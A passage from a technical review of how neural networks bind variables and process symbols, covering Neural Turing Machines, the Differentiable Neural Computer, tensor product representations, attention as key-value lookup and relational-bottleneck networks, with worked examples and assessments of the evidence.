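| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven-step routes on the London Underground | 98.8% |
| Shortest four-step paths on the Underground | 55.3% |
| Four-step relations in a family tree, such as "maternal great uncle" | 81.8% |

The figure for shortest paths is low, even though the set-up made the task easier by allowing only moves along existing connections. The network was much better at following instructions through a stored structure than at searching the structure for a route.

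### A plan in the memory

The third set of experiments used a block puzzle called Mini-SHRDLU, with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. An agent could move the top block of one column to another column. It first received several goals, each labeled with a letter and made up of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received one letter and had to carry out that goal. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes but never shows the right moves. In 20 training runs of each kind of network, the Differentiable Neural Computer completed the whole series of lessons, but the LSTM did not.

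Graves and colleagues then looked for signs of planning. They recorded the memory just after the network had stored a goal, many steps before it received the letter specifying which goal to pursue, and trained a simple classifier on these recordings to predict the network's first move. The classifier was right 89% of the time over 800 episodes, compared with 17% for guesses based on how common each move was. The researchers conclude that the network already had a plan when it stored the goal.

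The result shows that the stored information already largely determined the first move. It is weaker evidence that the network read a plan back from memory and followed it, because a linear probe cannot show that, and a goal and the board together largely determine the best first move anyway. Activation patching, with the stored vector taken from another episode, would test this directly.

### Which tasks need which memory

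Graves and colleagues chose the tasks in their two papers themselves. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, instead trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from the theory of computation. The Chomsky hierarchy predicts what memory each task requires. Regular tasks, such as arithmetic modulo a fixed number, need only a fixed set of states. Context-free tasks, such as reversing a string, need a stack. Context-sensitive tasks, such as adding binary numbers or writing a string out twice, need a tape on which any place can be reached.

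The comparison included simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. It also included two networks with an external memory. The stack network is a recurrent network that mixes push, pop and do nothing at each step, in proportions it sets. The tape network mixes five operations. Three of them write and then move left, move right or stay, and the other two jump left or right.

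The researchers trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on longer ones. The simple recurrent networks and the transformers generalised on regular tasks at most. LSTMs also generalised on tasks that need only a counter, which fits what Weiss and colleagues found in LSTM cells. Only the stack and tape networks generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. More training data did not help the other networks generalise, even when they fitted the training strings perfectly.

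Each score is the best of ten training runs, so it measures whether a kind of network can find the rule at all and is a poor guide to how often it will. The networks also could not reread their own output, which language models can use as a memory. Within those limits, this is the best evidence that the kind of memory matters, because all the networks had the same tasks and conditions.

### Why researchers stopped using them

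Despite these results, the machines fell out of use. Aleš (2016) gives two reasons in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*. Training treats every time step as another layer, so the network is in effect very deep and hard to train, and reading the whole memory at every step does not scale. The Differentiable Neural Computer had a similar scaling problem with its link table, which grows with the square of the number of slots, although its designers found an approximation that needs fewer resources.

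Speed was another obstacle. A head's position at each step depends on its position at the previous one, so a computer has to process a sequence in order. A transformer can process a whole training text at once. For each word, it stores a key for finding it and a value to return, and it never has to learn where to write.

Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, measured how unreliable the 2014 Neural Turing Machine is. They fixed its sharpening step, which could divide by zero, and trained ten copies on each of six tasks from the Delétang benchmark. Training used inputs of up to 40 symbols, and testing used 41 to 120. The best Neural Turing Machine on each task was perfect, whereas the best transformer scored 65% and the best LSTM 14%, each on its best task. But only 35% of the Neural Turing Machine runs were perfect, even though their average accuracy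 was 0.97.

Their faster version removes content lookup and makes each head's movement depend only on the current input. Moving forward two slots and then back one is the same as moving forward one, and such moves can be added up in any grouping, so many processors can add them at the same time. This made the machine 3.6 to 18.5 times faster, and 55% of its runs were perfect, but its failures were worse. It also has to write out its intermediate steps, because it has no hidden state to keep them in, and it loses its speed advantage when it generates symbols one at a time.

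### Writing the program by hand

Another way to avoid unreliable training is to calculate the weights instead. *Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026) reports that a Differentiable Neural Computer learned to find the minimum of a short array but failed on much longer ones. Leon calculated all the weights of his own machine, which has a controller, a memory and several small network modules.

To find the minimum of an array, the machine stores the array, the current position, and the smallest value so far in memory. One module copies the first element, another compares values, and a third stops the machine. The comparing module computes the minimum exactly, as min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2, and adds one to the position. At each step, the controller switches on one module and supplies the addresses to read and write. The lookups use a softmax so sharp that each effectively selects one slot.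 The machine finds the correct minimum for any array that fits in memory. A second program sorts an array of n elements in n(n + 1)/2 steps.

A third program runs A*, a search for the shortest route, but only on one graph with seven nodes. Leon derived the weights from a list of all the states the search would pass through on that graph, so a different graph would need different weights. The A* machine therefore stores the structure of one particular search, whereas the machine that finds a minimum applies the same operation to any values.

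### A memory the controller cannot see

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) explains why networks often learn a rule that holds only up to the training length. Suppose a network reverses a string by storing each symbol under its position. If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, position 41 is new to the network, and the examples don't determine what it should do there. The paper proposes hiding positions from the controller altogether.

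Their machine tracks its position with clocks. A clock is a set of counters that cycle with different lengths. With lengths of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, for example, it returns to the same reading after 2,310 steps. The controller can move the clocks forward or back but has no access to their readings. It can only look up what it stored the last time a clock had the same reading as now. To reverse a string, it moves a clock forward by one for each input symbol and back by one for each output symbol. The same eight situations then arise at every string length, and all eight already occur in strings of two symbols.

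He and Wu built this memory into the machine and trained only the controller, on strings of up to 40 symbols. On strings of 41 to 500 symbols, the machine solved nine of the 15 tasks in the Delétang benchmark. Five of the nine, including reversal, duplication and binary addition, are tasks that no LSTM or transformer solves; the best published scores for those networks range from 64.5% to 95.1%. Of the other six tasks, the machine failed to learn bracketed arithmetic, solving equations, sorting, multiplication and square roots, and on the sixth, one run in three did not generalise. He and Wu had predicted three of these failures, because no known procedure for those tasks keeps pace with the input using three clocks.

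The clocks can also be replaced after training. With cycles of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, whose product is just over a million, machines trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Reversal is an easy rule to identify from short examples, however. After training on sums of up to ten symbols, the machine learned a rule that agreed with addition on all of them but differed from it on longer ones.

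In a further experiment, He and Wu kept the lookups blurred at test time, so that each read averaged over neighbouring readings, much as in a Neural Turing Machine. Every run still fitted the training strings, but at length 500 accuracy on the tasks that use stored symbols fell to between 48% and 71%. Blurred reads make training possible, but they seem to need to become exact afterwards for the learned rule to work at any length.

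### Do these machines answer the objections of 1988?

Graves and colleagues (2014) attributed two objections to Fodor and Pylyshyn: that networks cannot bind a value to a variable, and that networks with fixed-size inputs cannot handle structures of varying size. By 2017, the published results of both Graves machines had answered these objections as claims about what networks can do. The machines bind items to slots in external memory, find them again, and process lists longer than any they were trained on.

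The Differentiable Neural Computer also shows something closer to systematicity. The Underground map contains connections in both directions between Oxford Circus and Tottenham Court Road, and the network stored both in the same format. A classifier could recover the start, destination and line from a slot, so the stored triple has the kind of parts that matter for representing both aRb and bRa.

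Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that networks could do symbol-like computation but denied that being a network guarantees it, and later evidence supports them. If only about a third of a Neural Turing Machine's training runs find a rule that holds at every tested length, the memory makes the rule possible but doesn't ensure that training finds it. The Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer also match a key against the same vector that they return, so finding an item depends partly on its content. Key-value attention and the later Emergent Symbol Binding Network avoid this by matching against one vector and returning another.

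He and Wu come closer to a guarantee. They prove that for a controller that has a limited number of states and sees only symbols and matches, there is some training length beyond which any controller that fits the examples correctly is also correct on every input the memory can hold. But the guarantee depends on a memory built to work like a Turing machine's tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call this an implementation of a symbol system, the one role they left for networks. He and Wu's result adds to that account by explaining how such a system could learn its rules from short examples.

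### What a record of reads and writes explains

Every read and write produces a list of weights over the memory slots, so a researcher can see which stored items contributed to an answer. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes plotting the slots that the controller read as it produced each answer. When the network followed a route on the London Underground, one read head used the temporal links to fetch the route instructions in order. The other searched for a triple using the current station and line, with the destination left blank, and the slot it found supplied the next station.

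Such a record can also explain a mistake. In one of the 2014 tasks, the Neural Turing Machine predicted the next bit of a sequence from the five bits before it, and used its memory to count what had followed each pattern. At one wrong prediction, it appears to have read the slot for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101, so the error seems to have come from the lookup, not the counting method.

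The record does not show why the controller sent the head to a particular location, which depends on the controller's weights. The stored vectors are not labelled either, so the Underground analysis needed a trained classifier to turn them into station names. An LSTM controller can also keep information in its own hidden state, which the record does not show. Graves and colleagues noted in 2014 that a feedforward controller is easier to interpret for this reason. Leon's machine has none of these gaps because he assigned a meaning to every cell before building the network.

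Changing the memory is a stronger test than observing it. He and Wu predicted that a reversal machine whose clocks repeat after L steps would get the first L answers right on a longer string of random bits, and half of the rest by chance. With L = 60 and a string of 240 symbols, the predicted accuracy is (60 + 90)/240, or 62.5%. They swapped in clocks of several sizes without retraining, and measured accuracy differed from the prediction by 0.27 percentage points on average.

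## How can a vector store a structure whose parts can be recovered?

An external memory keeps items apart in different slots, but a hidden state is a single vector. Adding word vectors together loses the information about who saw whom. Paul Smolensky's tensor products preserve this information by multiplying each filler by its role before adding. Smolensky (1990) explains in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

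### Binding by multiplication

The tensor product of two vectors, written f ⊗ r, is the table of every entry of f times every entry of r. Suppose Ann is (1, 2), Bill is (3, 1), the role of seer is (1, 0) and the role of the one seen is (0, 1). Each binding is then a matrix of two rows and two columns, and a sentence is the sum of its bindings:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ seer | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
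| Bill ⊗ seen | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| **"Ann saw Bill"** | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Bill ⊗ seer | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ann ⊗ seen | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| **"Bill saw Ann"** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences have different matrices, whereas the plain sum of Ann and Bill is (4, 3) for both. (The verb would take a third role, and the role vectors would then need three entries.)

Multiplying the matrix by the seer's role vector recovers who saw someone. For "Ann saw Bill", the first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for Ann. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the vector for Bill. Smolensky calls this unbinding. The multiplication is the same whoever the seer is, so it fits the definition of symbol-like processing.

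In this example each role vector has a single 1, so each column of the matrix is one of the fillers. The matrix is two slots side by side. Smolensky points out that nearly all earlier networks for structured data were special cases of this kind. NETtalk, for instance, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions.

### When roles overlap

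Roles can also share units. Suppose the role of the one seen is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The matrix for "Ann saw Bill" then has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2.8, 2.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 times Bill. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. If both role vectors have length 1, the factor multiplying Bill is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors, here 0.6.

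Exact recovery needs a different vector for reading, one whose product with the seer role is 1 and whose product with the other role is 0. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, since its product with the other role is 0.6 − 0.75×0.8 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by it gives 2.8 − 0.75×2.4 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.75×0.8 = 2, which is the vector for Ann. The vector that recovers Bill is (0, 1.25). Mathematicians call these dual vectors, and Smolensky proves that they exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A network can then recover every part exactly.

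Two-number role vectors allow only two independent roles. With a third, the matrix would have to hold three fillers, or six numbers, in its four entries. Smolensky also analyzed random role vectors of length 1 with N entries, where the network reads with the role vectors themselves. Each other role then adds an intrusion that averages about √(2/(π(N − 1))), ignoring signs. For N = 100 this is 0.08, so the intrusions add up to the size of the correct answer at about 13 bindings. For N = 10,000 this happens at about 126 bindings. Smolensky notes that this estimate is pessimistic because positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. With random role vectors, the number of bindings has no sharp limit, unlike in Kriete and colleagues' model, which has a fixed number of stripes.

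Multiplication alone does not solve the problem of two verbs. If agent and patient are the only noun roles, swapping Mary and Sally in "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" leaves the total unchanged. Letting a whole clause fill a role solves this. Binding one clause's matrix to "cause" and the other's to "effect" keeps their parts separate and records which clause is the reason for the other. But each level of nesting multiplies the size. With 100-number words and 10-number roles, a clause takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence made of such clauses takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

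### Keeping the vector short

Vector-symbolic architectures avoid this growth by binding two vectors into a third of the same length. Their three operations are binding, addition, and a fixed reordering of a vector's entries to mark order or structure (Dhayalkar, 2026). In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar argues that attention is itself an approximate form of unbinding.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, bind by circular convolution. This amounts to computing the tensor product and adding up its entries along the diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. With the original roles, the matrix for "Ann saw Bill" had rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Its diagonals add up to 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the sentence becomes (2, 5). "Bill saw Ann" becomes (5, 2), so the two sentences still have different vectors after compression.

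Reading them back is no longer exact. Convolution with (1, 0) changes nothing, so unbinding the seer from (2, 5) returns (2, 5), which is Ann plus a scrambled version of Bill. The system then finds the closest word in its vocabulary. The cosine is 0.997 with Ann and 0.65 with Bill, so it returns Ann. If the vocabulary also contained a Carl at (2, 5), it would wrongly return Carl.

Longer vectors make such mistakes rarer. Suppose each vector is a random list of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying the sum by a role undoes that role's binding, since (−1)² = 1, and turns every other binding into noise. To identify the stored word, the system multiplies the result entry by entry with each word's vector and adds up the products. The right word scores about 1,000, while wrong words score around 0, with a standard deviation of about √(1,000·n)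 for n bindings. With 10 bindings the standard deviation is 100, and a mistake is very unlikely. With 100 bindings it is 316, and in a vocabulary of 10,000 words some wrong word will usually score highest. So a fixed length limits both how many bindings the vector can hold and how many words the system can tell apart.

### Do trained networks do this?

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether recurrent networks develop tensor products through training alone. Each network had an encoder, which compressed a sequence of up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder, which produced an output sequence from that vector. In the basic task, the decoder had to reproduce the input sequence.

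The researchers then tried to replace the encoder with a formula. They guessed a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, and fitted one vector per digit, one vector per role and a final linear map to make the sum of tensor products as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. Next, they connected the formula to the original decoder without further training and counted how often the output was still correct. This test is stricter than a linear probe because the formula has to supply everything the decoder uses. The formula also gives a digit the same vector wherever it stands, so a good fit means that digits and positions combine uniformly.

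The results depended on what the network had learned to do:

| Task | Roles from the left | Roles from the right | Roles from both ends | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort the digits | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Sorting depends only on which digits occur and how often, and the networks trained to sort seem to have discarded most of the information about the digits' original order. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them.

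The 1990 theory implies that exact recovery of a six-digit sequence needs role vectors with at least six entries, because the sequence has six positions. The results for the reversing network agree closely with this. The formula reached 99% with six entries, 67% with five and 14% with three.

In an appendix, McCoy and colleagues measured how compression affects performance. On the reversing network, with vectors of 20 entries and roles from the right, circular convolution scored 4.5% and the tensor product scored 99%. With 60 entries, circular convolution reached 96%, but it still failed with roles from both ends (7%), which worked well for the tensor product. It needed about 4,600 fitted numbers, compared with 24,000 for the tensor product with 20 entries. The researchers regard these experiments as preliminary.

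The approximation failed for networks that read and wrote in both directions. With every set of roles tested, it got at most 18% of the sequences right. These networks were also worse at the task, with 83% correct. They may have used roles that nobody tried, an encoding other than tensor products, or no reliable method, and the test does not distinguish these possibilities.

The method was also much less informative about sentences. McCoy and colleagues applied it to four existing networks that turn English sentences into vectors for purposes such as rating film reviews. On most tasks, a formula that ignored word order did about as well as any other. For some networks, judging whether one sentence follows from another was an exception. The formula for a network called SPINN led to the same judgment as the original 76% of the time with tree-shaped roles, against 58% without positions. For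 another network, Skip-thought, no choice of roles gave more than 37%. The researchers suspect that the sentence vectors contain a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure.

The digit experiments are therefore good evidence that training can produce something very like a tensor product. They don't test systematicity in the strong sense, because every digit will have appeared in every position across the 40,000 random training sequences, so no filler was new to its role.

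### Writing the program first

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) wrote a symbolic program and then calculated the weights of a transformer that carries it out.

The main example is a puzzle with meaningless symbols. The network is given one worked case, in which B C V D E becomes D E V B C, and then a new string, F G V J K L. The right answer is J K L V F G, because the parts on either side of V change places. The network has to infer this rule from the one worked case, and the parts can differ in length.

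The program is a production system, a list of if-then rules of a kind long familiar in symbolic AI. Every position in the text carries a small record of variables. They include the symbol, its position, the region it belongs to (for example, the question or the answer of the worked case), and its field (first part, separator or second part). One group of rules fills in these records for the prompt. Another group writes the answer symbol by symbol:

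- If the current part is unfinished, copy its next symbol.
- If it is finished, check which part comes next in the answer of the worked case, find that part in the new question, and copy its first symbol.

The worked answer begins with the second part, so the new answer begins with J and continues with K and L. The separator comes next, by the second rule.

Two compilers in sequence turn the rules into weights, with one layer per rule. Each position's record is stored in the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Attention checks a rule's condition by looking for a position whose record matches exactly, and the rule's action adds a vector that changes one variable.

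A layer can change one variable in a tensor product representation and leave the others alone. To make Bill the seer in "Ann saw Bill", the layer reads out the current seer's vector, subtracts it from Bill's to get (2, −1), binds the difference to the seer role, and adds the result to the matrix. Its rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) become (3, 3) and (1, 1), which represents "Bill saw Bill". The vector bound to the seen role has not changed.

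The program that Smolensky and colleagues compiled gives each variable its own units. They prove in an appendix that the method works just as well when variables are spread over shared units, provided the role vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. They therefore suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that a trained transformer might run a similar program that can't be identified by looking at any single unit.

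The rule language can express any computable function, so this is a very general proof that transformers can process symbols. However, it applies to a modified transformer whose attention selects a single exact match instead of mixing several and whose layers can repeat. The paper also limits its claim to what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about implementation applies here too. Smolensky himself warned in 1990 that networks that merely implement symbolic systems would be as brittle as those systems.

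A trained network looks quite different from the compiled program. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Smolensky and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer on about 280,000 puzzles of this type, with one, two or four parts of one, two or four symbols each. It solved 99.97% of new puzzles of the same kind, but 69% when parts had seven symbols and 22% when there were seven parts. When the parts contained symbols it had seen in training only in one-symbol copying exercises, it solved 0.7%. Changing the symbols this way would not affect the compiled program, because its rules refer to no particular symbols except the markers for questions and answers.

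Models with much broader training did better. In September and October 2024, the researchers gave puzzles built from random two-letter "words" to twelve language models that had no special training on such puzzles. GPT-4 scored highest, with 75 out of 100 correct. Those models are now old, and the scores don't show how GPT-4 reached its answers, but a network that had only memorised what to do with particular symbols could hardly have got so many right.

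## How does attention bind a variable to a value?

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined attention in a single equation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The equation describes a lookup in a table with two columns. Each row has a key, used to find the row, and a value, which the lookup returns. K contains the keys, V contains the values, and Q contains the queries, which are vectors that specify what to look for. The network scores each key by taking its dot product with a query, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

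With the vectors from the tensor-product example, "Ann saw Bill" becomes a table with two rows:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| seer: (1, 0) | Ann: (1, 2) |
| seen: (0, 1) | Bill: (3, 1) |

To retrieve the seer, the network needs a query that points the same way as the seer's key, such as (10, 0). Its dot products with the two keys are 10 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 7.07 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.999 and 0.001. The output is (1.00, 2.00) to two decimal places, which represents Ann. For "Bill saw Ann", the names swap places in the value column, and the same query returns Bill.

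The scores don't depend on the values, so the lookup finds the right row even if the name in it never occurred in training. The key works as a pointer, and the row binds the role to its filler.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works. If the entries of a query and a key are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 for the 64-entry keys of the original transformer. Scores of that size push softmax towards giving all the weight to one value. A small change in the scores then makes almost no difference to the output, so the gradients used in training become very small.

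The two columns are less separate in a real transformer than in this example. In self-attention, the query, key and value at each position come from multiplying one vector by three different weight matrices, so training may put information about the name into the key. The equation allows any value to be bound to a role, but whether a particular network does this depends on its learned matrices.

### Where the two columns came from

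*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) already used two vectors for each stored item. The network answered questions from bAbI, the collection of very short stories. It turned each sentence into one vector for matching and another for output, and combined these with dot products and softmax as above, but without dividing by √d. It then added the result to the question's vector and repeated the lookup. If Sam walks into the bedroom and drops the apple there, the first lookup can find who had the apple and the second where he was. On questions that need two facts, the error was 62% with one lookup and 15.6% with two.

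In that network, both vectors came from the same sentence. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) put different information in the key and the value. For example, one key contained "Blade Runner" and "directed by", and its value was "Ridley Scott". With a database of such facts, this network answered 93.9% of questions about films correctly, compared with 78.5% for a memory network that stored each whole fact in one slot.

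The transformer kept the lookup and removed the recurrent network around it. All positions supply rows and queries at once. Each attention layer of the original model ran eight lookups in parallel, because a single lookup averages information from different positions.

A year later, Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, used attention to keep instructions apart from data. Their MAC network answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as the colour of the ball left of the cube. It has two hidden states. The control state, a weighted average of the question's words, determines what to look for next, and the memory state holds the result so far. The control state can influence the memory state only through attention weights and gates. MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR, a benchmark of such questions. When Hudson and Manning merged the two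 states, the score fell to 93.75%. Merging them did more harm when examples were scarce, reducing accuracy by 20.2% with a tenth of the training data.

### A controller that never receives the images

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, made the separation much stricter. In their Emergent Symbol Binding Network, an encoder turns each image into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, and an LSTM controller has to solve the task without ever receiving the images or their embeddings. The two parts are connected only through a memory with two columns, one for keys that the controller writes and one for the embeddings, which are the values.

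The network takes in one image per step. At step t, it does the following:

1. The encoder computes the embedding z(t).
2. The controller updates its hidden state using what it read at the previous step. It then produces a new key k(t) and a gate g(t) between 0 and 1.
3. The network scores each stored embedding against the new one, s(i) = z(i)·z(t). It turns the scores into weights, w = softmax(s), and into confidence values, c(i) = σ(γ·s(i) + β), where training sets γ and β.
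4. The controller will receive r(t) = g(t)·Σᵢ w(i)·[k(i), c(i)], which is the weighted average of the stored keys with their average confidence attached.
5. The network adds a row to the memory with the key k(t) and the value z(t).

This lookup matches an image against the value column and returns a key, so it finds the role that an image has filled. Finding the image that fills a given role needs a lookup by key, as in the "Ann saw Bill" table. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, trained a version of the network that also generates the missing image of a puzzle.

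Suppose a puzzle has two rows. The first contains a heart, a star and a moon, and the second contains a moon, a heart and a gap. Both rows must have the same three images in any order, so the star is missing. The controller writes three keys, which we can call "first", "second" and "third", one for each image in the first row. When the moon appears again, its embedding matches the third entry in memory, and the controller gets back "third". When the heart appears again, the controller gets back "first". The network then goes through four possible answers, and the right one is the image for which the controller gets back "second". If we replace the heart, star and moon with any other three images, the controller receives nearly the same sequence of inputs, so a rule learned on one set of images also works on the other.

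### Training on as few as two images

Webb and colleagues used 100 images, each showing a different typographic character, and four tasks:

- Same/different: decide whether two images are the same.
- Match-to-sample: given a pair of images, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation, same or different.
- Distribution-of-three: complete a puzzle like the one with the heart, star and moon.
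- Identity rules: work out whether a row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and complete a second row in the same way.

The researchers withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of the 100 images during training, and 98 in the same/different task. When they withheld any, they tested the network only on problems made from those images. Training sets usually had 10,000 problems, but only a few hundred for some tasks in the hardest conditions. With 98 images withheld, the network learned the same/different task from four problems made from the other two images.

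The network scored at least 95% in every condition. The other networks received the same images and most of them also did well until the training images became very few. With 15 training images, the transformer, the Neural Turing Machine and the LSTM scored between 92% and 100% on the four tasks. In the hardest condition of each task, the results were:

| Task | Images in training | Binding network | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | LSTM | Chance |
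|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 2 | 100% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 54.8% | 50% |
| Match-to-sample | 5 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 50% |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 25% |
| Identity rules | 5 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 25% |

The Neural Turing Machine's failure shows that an external memory is not enough. Its controller receives the image embeddings directly, so it can fit a small training set by learning about those particular images. The binding network also learned faster, reaching nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 weight updates. On all tasks except same/different, the other networks took thousands or tens of thousands of updates.

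### What each part contributes

When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, accuracy on same/different fell to chance (50%). The memory has only one row when the second image arrives, and softmax gives a single row a weight of 1 however badly it matches. Without the confidence value, the controller therefore gets back the same key whether the images are the same or different. Starting the memory with one learned default row also solved the problem, because softmax then had a second row to weigh against the first image's row. Match-to-sample took longer to learn without the confidence value, and the other two tasks, which only need the best match, were unaffected.

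Training the encoder made little difference to the network's accuracy. With an untrained encoder that multiplied the images by random weights, it still scored 100% on distribution-of-three and identity rules, and at least 93.8% on match-to-sample. Using the same untrained encoder cut the transformer's score on identity rules from 98.3% to 47.8%, even when all 100 images appeared in training.

The researchers also compared the keys that one trained network wrote for familiar and new images in the distribution-of-three task. When they plotted the keys in two dimensions, the two groups overlapped almost completely. Part of this overlap follows from the design. The controller has read nothing from memory when it writes its first two keys, so they are identical for every puzzle. The third key can depend on the images only through a single number, the confidence that the second image matches the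 first. A more informative result is that when an image reappeared, the key retrieved closely matched the one written at its first appearance, for both new and familiar images.

These tests check symbol-like processing more strictly than those of Kriete and colleagues, who tested words in new roles but never new words. After learning the task on three images, the version by Sinha and colleagues generalised almost perfectly to the other 97. However, the researchers had trained its encoder on all 100 images, so the 97 were not completely new to it.

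### How much did normalisation help?

All the scores in the table depend on a preprocessing step called temporal context normalisation. For each entry of the image embeddings, it subtracts the mean across the images in a problem and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, the binding network never got above chance on same/different, and with 95 images withheld it scored 51% on match-to-sample and 62% on distribution-of-three, but 95.2% on identity rules. Webb and colleagues note that longer training or other settings might have improved some of these results.

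Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) argue in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* that the normalisation step reveals whether the two images are identical. If an entry is 7 for one image and 3 for the other, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised entries are 1 and −1. Entries of 700 and 3 would also become 1 and −1, while 7 and 7 become 0 and 0. The dot product of two normalised embeddings is therefore 0 if the images are identical and negative otherwise. At the start of training (γ = 1 and β = 0), the confidence value is 0.5 for identical images and almost 0 for images that differ in 20 entries, whatever the images show.

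In match-to-sample, the researchers also normalised each pair separately, which gave the network information about which images belonged together. Altabaa and Lafferty's objection is strong for these two tasks, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the other networks had the same help and still failed when trained on few images. The evidence supports a combination of normalisation and separation, and the identity-rules result is the clearest sign that separation works by itself.

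### Is the memory necessary?

Webb and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalisation requires a capacity for variable binding. In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022), Kerg and colleagues tested a much simpler network, CoRelNet, on the same tasks. It computes the dot product of every pair of embeddings, applies softmax to each row of the resulting table, and passes the table to an ordinary feedforward network. CoRelNet has no controller, stored keys or time steps, yet it generalised better than Webb and colleagues' binding network. However, it needs a fixed number of images.

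So the four tasks require a network to detect which images are the same, not to store a value and fetch it later. Kerg and colleagues found that giving the final stage access to the embeddings as well made generalisation worse, because the network could then overfit to the training images.

They also trained the networks on puzzles with one set of shapes and tested them on another. All of them used normalisation.

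| Puzzle | Binding network | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects the same? | 60.9% | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 81.1% | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 49.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Do the objects share colour, shape, both or neither? | 31.2% | 47.2% | 89.1% |

The last puzzle is hard for a network that keeps only one similarity score per pair, because a single number cannot easily show that two objects share a colour but not a shape. The transformer, which keeps information about the objects themselves, did far better. Irrelevant features cause a related problem. When Kerg and colleagues gave the objects random background colours that the networks had to ignore, even a trained encoder often did poorly.

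Altabaa and Lafferty's network computes 16 learned similarity scores for each pair of objects and compares groups of three with learned templates. They tested it without normalisation on a task based on the card game Set, where cards vary in number, colour, fill and shape. It scored 97.9% on combinations that were not in its training data, whereas CoRelNet and a transformer each scored 56.3%. With only one similarity score per pair, nine out of ten training runs stayed below 65%.

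### The relational bottleneck

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general principle behind these designs, the relational bottleneck, which is any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to later reasoning. If the objects are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the later stages receive r(x₁, x₂), r(x₁, x₃) and r(x₂, x₃), where r is typically a dot product of learned vectors. If 1 means "same" and 0 means "different", the pattern ABA gives (0, 1, 0) and ABB gives (0, 0, 1). A network that receives only (0, 1, 0) cannot distinguish images of dogs and cats from images of planes and cars, so it has to learn a rule that covers both.

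On this view, the binding network computes one row of CoRelNet's table at each step. A third design, the Abstractor, builds the bottleneck into attention. It computes queries and keys from the objects, as a transformer does, but its values are learned vectors that are the same for every input. Queries and keys come from different weight matrices, so the score of a against b can differ from the score of b against a, and the network can represent relations such as "greater than". The Abstractor learned to sort objects much faster than a transformer did.

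The review also describes a counting experiment in which networks learned to hand over a requested number of objects. The binding network learned the numbers one to four slowly and then higher ones quickly, much as children do at around five. The transformer took roughly the same time to learn each new number, and the LSTM took longer with each one.

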